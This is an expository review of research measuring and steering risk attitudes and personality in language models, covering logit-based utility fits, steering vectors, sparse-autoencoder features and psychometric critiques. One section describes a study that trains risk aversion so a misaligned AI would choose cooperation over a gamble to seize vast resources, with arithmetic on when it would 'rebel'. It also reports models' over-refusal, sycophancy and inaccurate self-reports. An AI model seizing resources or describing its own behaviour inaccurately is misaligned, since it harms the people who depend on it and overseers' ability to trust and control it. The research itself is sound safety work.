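Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models with pairs of investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return μ, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation σ, from 10% to 55%, which measures how much the return varies. The models had to answer A or B immediately, without reasoning. The researchers read the logits of the seven open models and estimated those of the five proprietary ones from repeated answers. They then fitted this utility function:

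V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A positive β means risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 35%. The riskier portfolio's expected return is 6 percentage points higher, but its term in brackets is larger by 1,108. An investor is therefore indifferent between the two when β is 6/1,108, or about 0.0054, and prefers the safer portfolio when β is higher.

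All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. They also differed in κ, the amount by which a one-point difference in V changes the difference in logits. By the fitted formula, Gemma 4 31B (β = 0.0045, κ = 1.48) would pick the riskier portfolio in the example 83% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B (β = 0.0091, κ = 0.04) would pick it 46% of the time. Llama is the more risk averse of the two by its β, but its κ is so low that its choice here would be close to random.

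### Is a parameter that changes with the prompt a preference?

All twelve models passed the most basic test of rationality. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, they gave it the higher probability every time. Most also ranked portfolios consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, with contradictory rankings in about 14% of the tested sets of three portfolios.

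The models did much worse on invariance, which here means that an option's value should not depend on its label or position. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio as both A and B, each letter should have had a probability of 50%. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, at roughly 58 to 42, while Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each almost always chose the same letter. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, and the researchers corrected for it in their estimates by showing each pair in both orders.

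The models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires that if someone is twice as likely to choose A as B, she remains twice as likely to do so when an option C that is worse than both is added. The models scored between 0.12 (Gemma 4) and 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B) on an index where 1 means that the odds do not change. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1, the model will still almost always make the same choice, but if they start at 2 to 1, it may not. Buchanan and Foster describe the order of a model's preferences as fairly stable and their intensity as unstable.

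Changing the wording of the question had a larger effect on some estimates of β. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other prompts, one that listed only the figures and one that replaced words such as "choose" with synonyms. They also had four of the models explain their reasoning before answering.

| β, in thousandths | Original prompt | Compact prompt | Synonyms | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
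| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse of these models with the original prompt, the least with the compact prompt and the most with the synonym prompt. In the example above, where the dividing line is 5.4 thousandths, it would lean towards the safer portfolio with the original and synonym prompts and towards the riskier one with the compact prompt. It makes little sense to say that this model has a risk preference of its own, although each estimate looks precise.

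The estimates for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B hardly depend on the wording. People's measured risk aversion also changes with the task, so some variation does not rule out a preference in a model. But there is good evidence that people's attitudes persist outside the task, such as the general factor that Frey and colleagues found to be stable over six months. For Gemma 4, the evidence comes from three similar prompts about portfolios. Its β summarizes well how it answers that kind of question, and would count as a preference if it also predicted the model's choices in tasks that do not mention returns and standard deviations.

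### Three ways to find a steering vector

A model's activations form a long list of numbers, which each of its layers updates. A steering vector is a second list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour:

new activations = old activations + c × vector

If the activations were just two numbers, (3, 5), and the vector were (0.6, 0.8), a multiplier c of 10 would change the activations to (9, 13). A negative c pushes them in the opposite direction. The prompt and the weights stay the same.

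The difficulty is finding a vector that corresponds to risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) compared three ways of finding one in Gemma-2-9B, one of the models that Buchanan and Foster later tested.

One method, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, has the model choose repeatedly between two gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. After each choice, the researchers keep the chosen gamble and replace the other with a random new one, for 3,000 choices in all. Gambles that the model favours stay in the sequence longer. If it picks gamble X over gamble Y three times out of four, X should appear three times as often as Y in the long run, so the frequencies measure how much the model prefers each gamble.

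Another method was to ask the model for its certainty equivalent for each gamble, which is the most it would pay to play. For both of these methods, the researchers then asked the model to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations. They used a regression to find the combination of activations that best predicted the measured preferences, and took the coefficients as the steering vector.

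The remaining method contrasts only words, subtracting the average activations for words such as "safety" and "guarantee" from those for words such as "danger" and "gamble".

Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors with multipliers from −900 to +900 on four choices. Two were an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000, and a 5% chance of $100 against a certain $5. The other two were the same choices with losses instead of gains. The vectors from sampled choices and certainty equivalents both made the model choose the risky option more often with positive multipliers and less often with negative ones. The vector from contrasting words, which separates talk of danger from talk of safety, had little effect, so it is apparently not the direction that governs the model's choices between gambles.

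Beyond lotteries, the same vectors changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 activities are, such as bungee jumping or trusting a stranger with personal information. When the vector from sampled choices pushed towards risk, the model described stealing a cable television connection as a relatively minor offence. Individual texts did not always match the average effect. For example, the model called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing" when the certainty-equivalent vector pushed towards caution.

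It is less clear that Zhu and colleagues found the model's risk preference. If the vectors from sampled choices and from certainty equivalents represent the same attitude, they should point in similar directions. They correlated at 0.64 in layer 41, close to the output, but at 0.04 in layer 10 and −0.63 in layer 1. The researchers chose the best layer for each vector using the same four choices on which they reported its effect, which probably makes the effects look somewhat larger than they would on new choices. The best layers for rating activities were different, and most were much earlier.

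A smaller version of the model, Gemma-2-2B, picked the risky option every time in all four choices, and none of the vectors changed this. It may be very strongly risk-seeking, or it may not have processed the choices properly. The vectors still changed its ratings of activities, so they did affect the model.

The sampled choices also did not match the predictions of either expected utility theory or prospect theory. Yet Buchanan and Foster's utility function, a form of expected utility, explained 91% of the variation in the same model's logits for portfolios. The tasks differ in many ways, but a formula that fits one well may not describe the model's attitude to risk in general.

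### Steering by learned features

A single activation usually contributes to many concepts, so it has no clear meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry, or feature, tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Researchers can read the list to see which concepts are active, and can strengthen a concept by adding its feature's direction to the activations.

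Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, also used this method on Gemma-2-9B. They took an existing autoencoder for the model, which has 131,072 features. They then had a language model write texts on 46 financial topics, found the 7,278 features that responded to those texts, and assigned each one to a topic such as hedging, monetary policy or risk aversion.

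They then asked the model to choose between a fund that tracks the American stock market and US Treasury bonds. In one condition, the prompt told it to be 10%, 20%, 30% and so on more risk averse than usual. In the other, they kept the prompt the same and gradually strengthened a feature labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts". Both methods made the model more likely to choose the bonds, but the probability rose smoothly as they strengthened the feature and jumped as they increased the percentage in the prompt. The jumps also occurred with GPT-5.5, a larger model, and smaller percentage steps.

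When the prompt asked for 100% more risk aversion, other topics also became more active. Risk aversion increased most, but the largest of the other changes was about half as big. Chen and colleagues call this "concept leakage" and argue that a researcher who compares a cautious persona with a neutral one cannot attribute the difference to risk aversion alone. The same problem would apply to the two prompts behind MoRA.

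Some of these concepts are in fact related to risk. Beta, which changed substantially, measures how strongly an investment moves with the market, and anyone who becomes more worried about risk has reason to think about it. The comparison between the two methods is also somewhat uneven. Adding one feature's direction at one layer is bound to change mainly that feature at that layer, while a prompt affects every layer from the start. Later layers may still turn the added caution into other concepts.

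The better evidence comes from questions where risk aversion should make no difference. In one, the model chose between two equally risky projects, worth $12 million and $7 million. It picked the $12 million project at every strength the researchers tried for the feature. But when they prompted it to be more and more risk-averse, it eventually switched to the $7 million project, and features related to capital budgeting became less active. A similar prompt made it answer incorrectly when asked what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise.

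Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to leakage. The prompt may also have made risk seem relevant. Someone told to "be 100% more risk averse" just before choosing between two projects might assume that the smaller one is safer, despite being told the risks are equal. Giving people the same instruction would show how often they make this mistake. Under either explanation, the wrong choice is a side effect that a measure such as MoRA would count as risk aversion if it appeared in a lottery task.

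Researchers can also use the features to check what models say about their own reasoning. Chen and colleagues had the model read newspaper articles, forecast 14 economic variables and rate how much each topic mattered to its forecast. They then compared the ratings with the topics that, according to the autoencoder, had influenced the forecasts. The two agreed only partly, and the correlation was not statistically significant for four of the variables. Mikaelson and colleagues relied on models' written explanations to work out why the models turned down gambles with a higher expected value. Those explanations may be similarly incomplete, although the models and the task were different.

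### Training a chosen risk attitude

Further training gave Wang and colleagues more control over a model's risk aversion than examples in a prompt did. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose β depended most on the wording, towards two chosen values. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the difference in logits that the chosen β implies:

target difference = κ × (difference in μ − β × difference in (σ² + μ²))

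Training then adjusted the weights to bring the model's actual difference closer to the target. With a target β of 0.0001, which is nearly risk neutral, the trained model had an estimated β of 0.000087 on new portfolios. With a target of 0.0045, the estimate was 0.00456. The paper reports that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each estimate is more than three of the paper's own standard errors from its target. These gaps are still far too small to matter to most investors.

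After training, whether an option was labelled A or B also had almost no effect on the models' choices. This was because the researchers penalized label bias and other inconsistencies during training, not because the models had a clearer preference. They tested the models on new portfolios in the same format, so the results do not show whether the new β would hold with the compact prompt or in a lottery.

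Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, studied whether risk aversion learned in one setting carries over to a very different one. They wanted to limit the damage from a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might have to choose between cooperating with people for a modest payment and trying to seize vast resources with a high chance of failure. If it were risk averse enough about resources, it would prefer the payment.

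The level of risk aversion matters a great deal. Suppose an AI with $1,000 can either cooperate and end up with $1 million, or rebel and end up with 10^20 dollars if it succeeds and its original $1,000 if it fails. With constant relative risk aversion and an r of 2, it would cooperate unless its chance of success were above about 99.9%. With an r of 0.5, it would rebel if the chance were better than about one in ten million, because its utility grows without limit as the prize grows. Nearly all of Holt and Laury's participants had an r below 1 at low stakes, so making an AI only as cautious as a typical person in that experiment would offer little protection against rebellion.

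Developers can't safely or cheaply train an AI on real choices with enormous stakes, and a future AI may recognise fake ones. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-8B only on gambles with prizes up to $100. They then tested it on prizes so large that the prompt had to include an explanation of their value, for example that 10^70 dollars could buy 10^60 times what $10 billion buys today.

Before training, the model chose the safer option, which the researchers call "Cooperate", in about 2% of these cases. This fits Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that the same model was nearly risk neutral. The figure was 70% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and 52% after direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It was 39% with a steering vector. The abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk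 Aversion in Language Models* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML gives slightly lower figures, 65% for fine-tuning and 46% for preference optimisation. It also reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on a Llama model.

The learned caution also partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user, and the training did not noticeably reduce the model's general knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues had found that training models to be ethical also made them more cautious. Zhang and colleagues trained for caution directly, but their model still took the riskier option in nearly a third of the most extreme cases, which they consider much too often for a safeguard.

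Even a rate of 100% would not show whether Qwen3-8B had learned to value extra resources less or had learned to work out which answer the training rewarded. Either would produce cautious answers on the test, where the model chose between descriptions of sums of money and had no plan to rebel and nothing to gain. But only a change in what the model values would be likely to restrain a misaligned AI that was pursuing its own goals. A separate model trained to judge written reasoning preferred risk-averse reasoning to the alternatives 99.6% of the time, which suggests that recognising a cautious answer is much easier than giving one reliably.

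The problem of scale also affects ordinary uses. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a hedge fund manager who tries out a model on a small sum before letting it manage the whole portfolio. If the model becomes more cautious as stakes rise, as four of the models they tested did, the trial will not show how it will handle the larger sum.

### How close is this to giving someone cortisol?

Adding a steering vector is more like giving a volunteer hydrocortisone than telling her to avoid risk, because nobody tells the model which answer to give. In some ways the experiment is easier to control than one on people. Researchers can give the same model the same question with and without the vector, at any strength, and remove the vector without after-effects. Human volunteers get tired, remember earlier questions and respond differently to the same dose.

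The two experiments differ most in how the researchers chose the intervention. Cortisol has a known role in the body, and Kandasamy and colleagues could not be sure in advance how it would change their volunteers' choices. Zhu and colleagues calculated two of their vectors from the model's preferences among gambles, then chose the layers where the vectors changed its choices most. Researchers can use these vectors to make the model choose more or less risky gambles, but this is much weaker evidence of what normally controls its choices. It is also unclear whether multiplying a vector by 900 produces activations that would ever occur in ordinary use.

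Researchers could address part of this problem by adding random vectors of the same length as a control and checking that they change risky choices less. The vector from contrasting words had only a weak effect, which already suggests that not every large change to the activations affects risky choices. Researchers could also look for cases where the activations move along the risk direction without intervention, such as when a user describes losing her savings, and check whether the model's advice then becomes more cautious. This would be closer to the earlier study of London traders, whose cortisol rose without a pill.

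Fine-tuning a model on cautious answers is more like teaching someone a rule for investing than changing her hormones. Training shows the model cautious choices repeatedly until it makes them without being prompted to be cautious. Someone who learned an investing rule this way might follow it with $100 but abandon it with her life savings, and an exam that used the same kind of question as the course wouldn't reveal whether she would.

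## What ways of measuring have been proposed instead?

Researchers can inspect or retrain a model only if its developer publishes the weights. For every other model, they depend on what it writes, so they still need tests. Some now argue against using tests that psychologists built for people, and a few have tried alternatives.

### The case against human tests

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* argues that treating a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing a model is. The paper begins with the example of a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may show a number although the robot has no pulse.

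The argument depends on how psychologists build a test. They choose the behaviour they want to describe, reduce it to a few traits and write items for a particular group, such as English-speaking adults. They give the items to a sample from that group, use factor analysis to check that the items measure the intended traits, and replace the ones that don't. They interpret scores only after these steps. A researcher who gives the finished test to a language model uses the scores without having done any of this for language models. The paper compares this to giving sixth-graders a university maths exam, where the scores might mostly reflect who can look up answers on a phone without getting caught.

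A human-like score proves little, because it can easily arise by chance. On one widely used Big Five questionnaire with 12 items per trait, people's average scores range from 2.89 for negative emotionality (neuroticism) to 3.66 for agreeableness. Random answers on a five-point scale average 3, and the average of 12 such answers falls between about 2.6 and 3.4 roughly two thirds of the time. The paper follows the psychologist Paul Meehl, who thought a theory gains support only from tests it could easily have failed.

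New tests have to meet the same standard. Agreement between two AI tests doesn't show that either one measures what its name suggests. Models that do well on one "intelligence" benchmark may also do well on another only because their developers used more computing power to train them.

The robot comparison is stronger than the argument behind it, because we know what a pulse is and can check a robot arm for a heart. We have no comparable way to find out whether a model has a personality, and the paper concedes that researchers cannot prove that it lacks one. They can only test whether the human traits explain its answers as well as they explain people's. The supposed error is therefore a lack of evidence, which further research could supply. Most of the research so far has counted against the human tests. For example, Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits were almost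 indistinguishable across 244 models.

### Six features of personality

An earlier short workshop paper by the same team, *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with the definition of personality. It reviewed the evidence in models for six features that psychologists commonly attribute to personality traits.

| Feature of a human trait | Evidence in language models |
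|---|---|
| It is an internal cause of behaviour | Mixed: answers are consistent in some studies but change with the test format in others |
| It is stable over time | Too little research to decide |
| It is consistent across situations | Mostly negative: answers change with the prompt, the persona and the conversation partner |
| It distinguishes individuals | Weak: most models describe themselves in similarly desirable terms |
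| It influences and predicts behaviour | Mixed |
| It is a good summary of behaviour | Poor: items such as "I leave my belongings around" do not apply, and models often refuse to answer |

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models do not fully meet any of the six conditions. But a lack of research on stability is much weaker evidence for this conclusion than repeated findings that answers change with the situation. The retest correlation of 0.88 from Mainz is also some evidence of stability, at least over one day.

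Part of the evidence against consistent traits is also weaker than it looks. Many of the cited studies show that a model will play an introvert or an extravert when prompted to, but an actor can do this without losing her own personality. Changes that nobody asked for, such as those caused by reordering the questions, are better evidence against a stable trait.

The workshop paper recommends studying how different response styles affect people's work with a model, instead of asking whether the model is "agreeable". It also suggests that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions and how well they adapt.

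### Can a score describe behaviour without implying a mind?

Some researchers use psychological vocabulary to describe models without claiming that the models have human traits. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) defines a model's "personality" as a pattern of questionnaire responses and uses "psychological profile" as shorthand for such patterns. It explicitly states that the profiles do not show traits in the human sense. Zierahn and colleagues also accept that personality tests might provide a standard vocabulary for how models interact with people, provided that researchers first check what the tests measure.

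This is a good answer to the charge of ontological error, since someone who claims only to summarise answers doesn't claim that they reflect any underlying trait. But while drivers can learn from the reviewer's word "nervous" how the car will handle, a questionnaire score defined this way is a guide to other behaviour only if someone shows that the two are correlated.

A score can also hide a response bias. A reader who sees the word "narcissist" in a title will probably forget that the paper defines it as a pattern of questionnaire answers.

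### Who is the respondent?

Suppose that model X makes seven safe choices on the Holt–Laury list under a cautious prompt and one under an adventurous prompt, while model Y makes five and three under the same prompts. Both average four, so if each model counts as one respondent, they have the same average attitude to risk. If each combination of model and prompt counts as a respondent, there are four, and the most cautious and the most adventurous are both model X.

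Researchers have not agreed on what counts as one respondent when testing language models. Meyer and colleagues count each model as one and use its default behaviour, which they consider most relevant to how people use it. They call the question of what makes a "model individual" unresolved. Other researchers treat a single model as a population, comparing the probabilities of its answers with the spread of answers in a human population.

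A third option is to treat the persona as the respondent. In *LLMs and Personalities*, researchers gave two personality questionnaires to models of different sizes under several personas. Larger models were more consistent under most personas, but the improvement varied by persona and trait, and was most predictable for the assistant persona. Consistency therefore seems to depend partly on the persona. But personas do not necessarily behave like a human sample, since Sühr and colleagues did not find the five traits in the differences between persona prompts either.

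Researchers could even treat each conversation as a separate respondent. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) describes model personality as volatile and "distributed", produced jointly by the input, the prompting method and the model's settings. It concludes that models need a new theory of personality that accounts for this. If this description is right, a score from one conversation may do little to predict the score in the next.

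The choice between measuring a model and measuring its conversations determines what counts as error. A researcher measuring the model averages out differences between conversations as noise, but those differences are the result for a researcher measuring conversations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* accepts that different choices may suit different evaluations, but calls on researchers to justify theirs in advance.

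It seems sensible to choose the respondent to suit the decision the test will inform. A bank that will always run a model with its own instructions should test the model with those instructions. A developer who wants to know whether a round of training made a model more cautious should compare the default versions before and after. MoRA treats the model as the respondent and the two prompts as treatments, which is reasonable for choosing an assistant that many users will instruct.

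### A questionnaire written for language models

An early alternative measured human traits without relying on self-report. *Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation* (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to detect personality in text and applied it to models' answers to open questions about situations. The results suggested that a model's personality is not an enduring characteristic, though a detector of human traits cannot show whether other traits would be more stable.

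Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, kept self-report but replaced the human traits. Earlier studies that found a gap between self-report and behaviour, such as *The Personality Illusion*, had used human questionnaires. Models may be unable to describe their own behaviour, or they may describe it well enough but differ in ways that human trait words do not capture. A questionnaire about what models actually do can help distinguish between these explanations.

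Contreras started with 12 kinds of behaviour on which models are known to vary, including over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), unrequested disclaimers and agreeing with users to please them. For each, he wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible responses, which makes 300 items. One statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." He left out statements about feelings and those with words such as "always" and "unnecessarily", since statements with such words tend to get the same answer from every model.

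He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, in a new conversation each time. The factors came from the answers instead of from the 12 starting categories. He kept 100 of the 240 statements, in five groups:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
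- boldness: giving original, confident and opinionated answers
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

The questionnaire's internal consistency is excellent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for every factor. The factors are also nearly the same in the first 15 runs as in the last 15, scoring at least 0.957 on a similarity index where 1 means identical loadings. Since both halves contain the same 25 models, this mainly shows that the models answer consistently. In a harder test, which repeated the analysis leaving out one developer's models at a time, at least 90% of the statements stayed on their original factor, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. A stricter confirmatory analysis fitted the data poorly.

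To find out how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five responses to each from all 25 models, for a total of 2,500. On the five factors, 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three language models rated the full set, each skipping those from its own developer. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

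| Factor | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and LLM judges | People's ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges mostly agreed about how the models behave, but the models' self-ratings were almost unrelated to either set of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly below average on guardedness, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

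Noisy ratings limit how high these correlations could go, but they do not explain the result. The reliability of people's guardedness ratings was 0.62, so a perfect self-report could have reached a correlation of about 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31 and the limit about 0.56, so the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the limit. Verbosity is the partial exception, though with 25 models the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

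Verbosity is the easiest of the five behaviours to count. Contreras points out that people describe themselves most accurately on traits that are easy to observe and carry little praise or blame. Even for verbosity, though, self-reports hardly predicted the number of words in a response (0.12). They were somewhat better at predicting how often a model offered further help (0.35).

Changing the constructs therefore does not make self-report reliable. The statements described behaviour that models do show, and the response format was the same as in an ordinary Big Five questionnaire. Most of the gap between self-report and behaviour remained, so human vocabulary can't be the main reason for it. Contreras suspects that training teaches models to describe themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making them behave accordingly. The responsiveness factor fits this suspicion, because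 it combines statements from 11 of the 12 starting categories into something like "good assistant".

He also acknowledges that a request to rate statements may bring out a survey-taking persona different from the one that answers users. The scenarios in his questionnaire, where the model chooses the response it would be most likely to give, offer some support for this. Their ranking of the 25 models was unrelated to the ranking from the ratings, with an average correlation of −0.07. Two forms of self-report about the same behaviour should agree much better than that if either is accurate.

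The study measures behaviour less thoroughly than self-report, with only four requests aimed at each factor. The average correlation of 0.09 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate correlation overall. The intervals for single factors are much wider, so self-report might still be moderately accurate for one or two of them.

The questionnaire's responsiveness scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings given by language-model judges, but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. A researcher who had used only the language-model judges might have declared that part of the questionnaire valid. The difference between the correlations is barely significant (p = 0.04) in a single uncorrected test, so the result needs replicating, but it is still a good reason to include human raters.

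### Inferring a disposition from many judgements

In another approach, researchers collect a model's reactions to a large, controlled set of stimuli and look for stable patterns, rather than asking the model to describe itself. Meyer and colleagues name two studies as first steps toward this.

In one of them, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete, moral or masculine a word is. With 107,083 words and five repetitions, this produced 74.9 million ratings. They divided each rating into parts:

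rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

For example, suppose ratings of excitement average 5 and models generally rate "avalanche" 2 points higher. One model rates words half a point higher than the other models do, but gives "avalanche" 1 point less than this would predict. Without noise, its rating is 5 + 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 6.5. Kriegmair and Wulff call the half point bias. The −1 is the model's idiosyncrasy, its particular reaction to this word.

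Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. In simulated data without idiosyncrasy, the figure stayed below 0.04%. A model's deviations on 13 scales also predicted its deviations on the remaining one 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did. So models differ in stable ways that a preference for high or low numbers cannot explain.

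A short questionnaire could easily miss such differences, because averaging over items removes them. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports the same problem in a study of how models judge stories in several languages. Averaging over stories removed the pattern that identifies a model, and average differences between languages were less reproducible when the answer format changed.

These idiosyncrasies may not amount to a disposition. A model might rate "avalanche" low because it has a mild reaction to danger or because its training text used the word mostly in discussions of geology. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in longer contexts and whether they predict behaviour. If a model really did find everything more exciting than other models do, their method would count this as bias, because the words have no reverse-keyed versions.

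Similarly, if a researcher asked models to rate how attractive thousands of gambles are, a model that disliked every gamble would look the same as one that preferred low numbers on the rating scale.

The other study, *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025), measured political bias with 89 statements from the World Values Survey, an established international survey, and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. It used each statement in its original form, in a reworded form and in a reversed form that expresses the opposite political view. It combined each version with ten ways of asking for a response, nine of which let the model answer freely. Three runs on 11 models gave 88,110 answers.

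A smaller language model then classified each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers trained it on 1,320 hand-labelled answers and tested it on another 264. It reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but only after they discarded the third of the answers on which it was least confident. If evasive answers are the hardest to classify, discarding them may make the models being studied look more opinionated than they are.

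For each political side, the score is the share of statements a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with:

bias = (score for right-wing statements − score for left-wing statements) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, for a score of 0.5. It agrees with 30% of the right-wing ones and disagrees with 50%, for a score of −0.2. Its bias is (−0.2 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.35, which is moderately left-wing. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides and has a bias of 0, so the formula removes the effect of a habit of agreeing, as a balanced questionnaire does.

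Most instruction-tuned models leaned left, GPT-4 was close to the centre, and base models were near zero on average, but their scores were very unstable. One Llama 2 base model scored as moderately left-wing when the researchers asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when they wrote "Please respond to the provided statement." Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 also shifted the results considerably. Faulborn and colleagues recommend reporting this variation along with the score, which seems right, since a researcher who had used only one wording would not have seen the problem.

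A written opinion is closer to ordinary use than a number on a scale, but it is still a response to a survey statement. The study does not show whether a left-leaning model also summarises the news with a left-wing slant.

### Standardising how researchers give the tests

Even a good test gives unclear results if researchers don't record exactly how they used it. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents software that makes psychometric experiments on language models easier to repeat. The researcher puts the models, prompt, personas, questionnaire and settings into one configuration file, which anyone can use to run the same experiment again. The program collects the answers, removes stray formatting, flags refusals, matches each remaining answer to one of the permitted options and exports the data.

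The team chose the default settings by comparing several versions of each part. A simple rule that looks for each option's wording and number matched answers to options more accurately than a language model they had trained for the purpose. The program rejected 1.2% of answers when the prompt asked for a fixed machine-readable format, and 2.0% when the instructions were written as if for a person.

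Their demonstrations show how much a test's details can affect its results. One used the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions, each with four answers numbered from 0 to 3 in order of increasing severity. In the usual order, GPT-4o mini scored in the range for mild mood disturbance and a Llama model in the range for moderate depression. When the researchers reversed the order and numbering of the answers, both scores fell enough to change the diagnosis, while a Qwen model's score rose slightly.

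Schelb and colleagues also gave 15 models three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. The first version asks whether diverting the trolley is morally permissible, the second asks the model to decide whether to divert it, and the third replaces the trolley with a crashing plane. Qwen 2.5 7B answered that diverting the trolley was permissible only 28% of the time, but diverted it every time it had to decide. Qwen 2.5 72B always diverted the trolley, but took the equivalent action with the plane only 46% of the time. Schelb and colleagues considered only two of the models consistent across all three versions.

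Standardisation makes a result repeatable but not necessarily valid. An experiment that always listed the answer options in their original order would find the Llama model moderately depressed every time, however well it was documented. The software's main benefit is that researchers can reverse the options or replace the prompt by editing a file, which leaves them less excuse for reporting only one version. Its record of unusable answers would also have helped with the smaller Llama model in the MoRA study.

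### What a measure of manipulability should report

None of these proposals measures how far a prompt can change a model's attitude to risk, but together with the results on risk prompts, they suggest what such a measure would need. The requirements below are a synthesis, not any one team's proposal, and the cautious and adventurous prompts from the MoRA study can be used for all of them.

One alternative is to report how far each prompt shifts a model from its starting point, and in which direction. Suppose a model makes four safe choices without either prompt, seven with the cautious one and three with the adventurous one, so its shifts are +3 and −1. Another model also starts at four but moves to six and two, so its shifts are +2 and −2. MoRA is 2 for both, although a user who wants more caution would prefer the first model. Signed shifts would also show when a model moves in the wrong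 direction, as DeepSeek-chat did.

A researcher could test whether a model responds to degrees of caution by asking for slightly, fairly and extremely cautious behaviour and reporting how much each step changes the number of safe choices. A model that jumps from four safe choices to nine at the mildest wording changes too abruptly for an investor, who needs gradual adjustment. Since models do better when a prompt names the level of caution, a second series of prompts should leave them to infer it, for example from whether the user's savings would cover two years of expenses, six months or one month.

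Option labels should be balanced, so that the safe option is A in half of the choices and B in the other half. Suppose the cautious prompt adds five safe choices when the safe option is A but only one when it is B. The average, three, is the shift in caution. A stronger preference for the letter A adds two safe choices in the first case and removes two in the second. The model should also make each choice separately instead of naming a row.

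One proposal is to test whether a prompt meant to change a model's caution also changes choices that caution shouldn't affect. The Holt–Laury list already contains one such choice, decision 10, where caution is no reason to choose A. If a model picks A there under the cautious prompt, it has become worse at the task, and its other safe choices are harder to interpret. Questions outside the list, such as Chen and colleagues' question about two equally risky projects, can serve the same purpose. Studies should report the number of errors on these questions with and without each prompt.

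A report of test results should show separately how much the model's answers shift in response to the user's instructions, to the same sentences in a web page, and to details such as the user's gender. Only the user's instructions should cause a large shift.

The researcher should check the two prompts against behaviour by putting each one before ordinary requests that do not mention lotteries. For example, the researcher could ask for a plan for a $20,000 inheritance and measure the share that the model puts into stocks. Where a simple figure is not enough, people who do not know which prompt the model received could rate how cautious each response is. Given Contreras's results, ratings by other language models alone would not be convincing.

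This last check can begin with a single model, because the researcher can compare its plans under the two prompts over many requests. The researcher would need many models to show that lottery shifts predict which ones will change their advice most. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.
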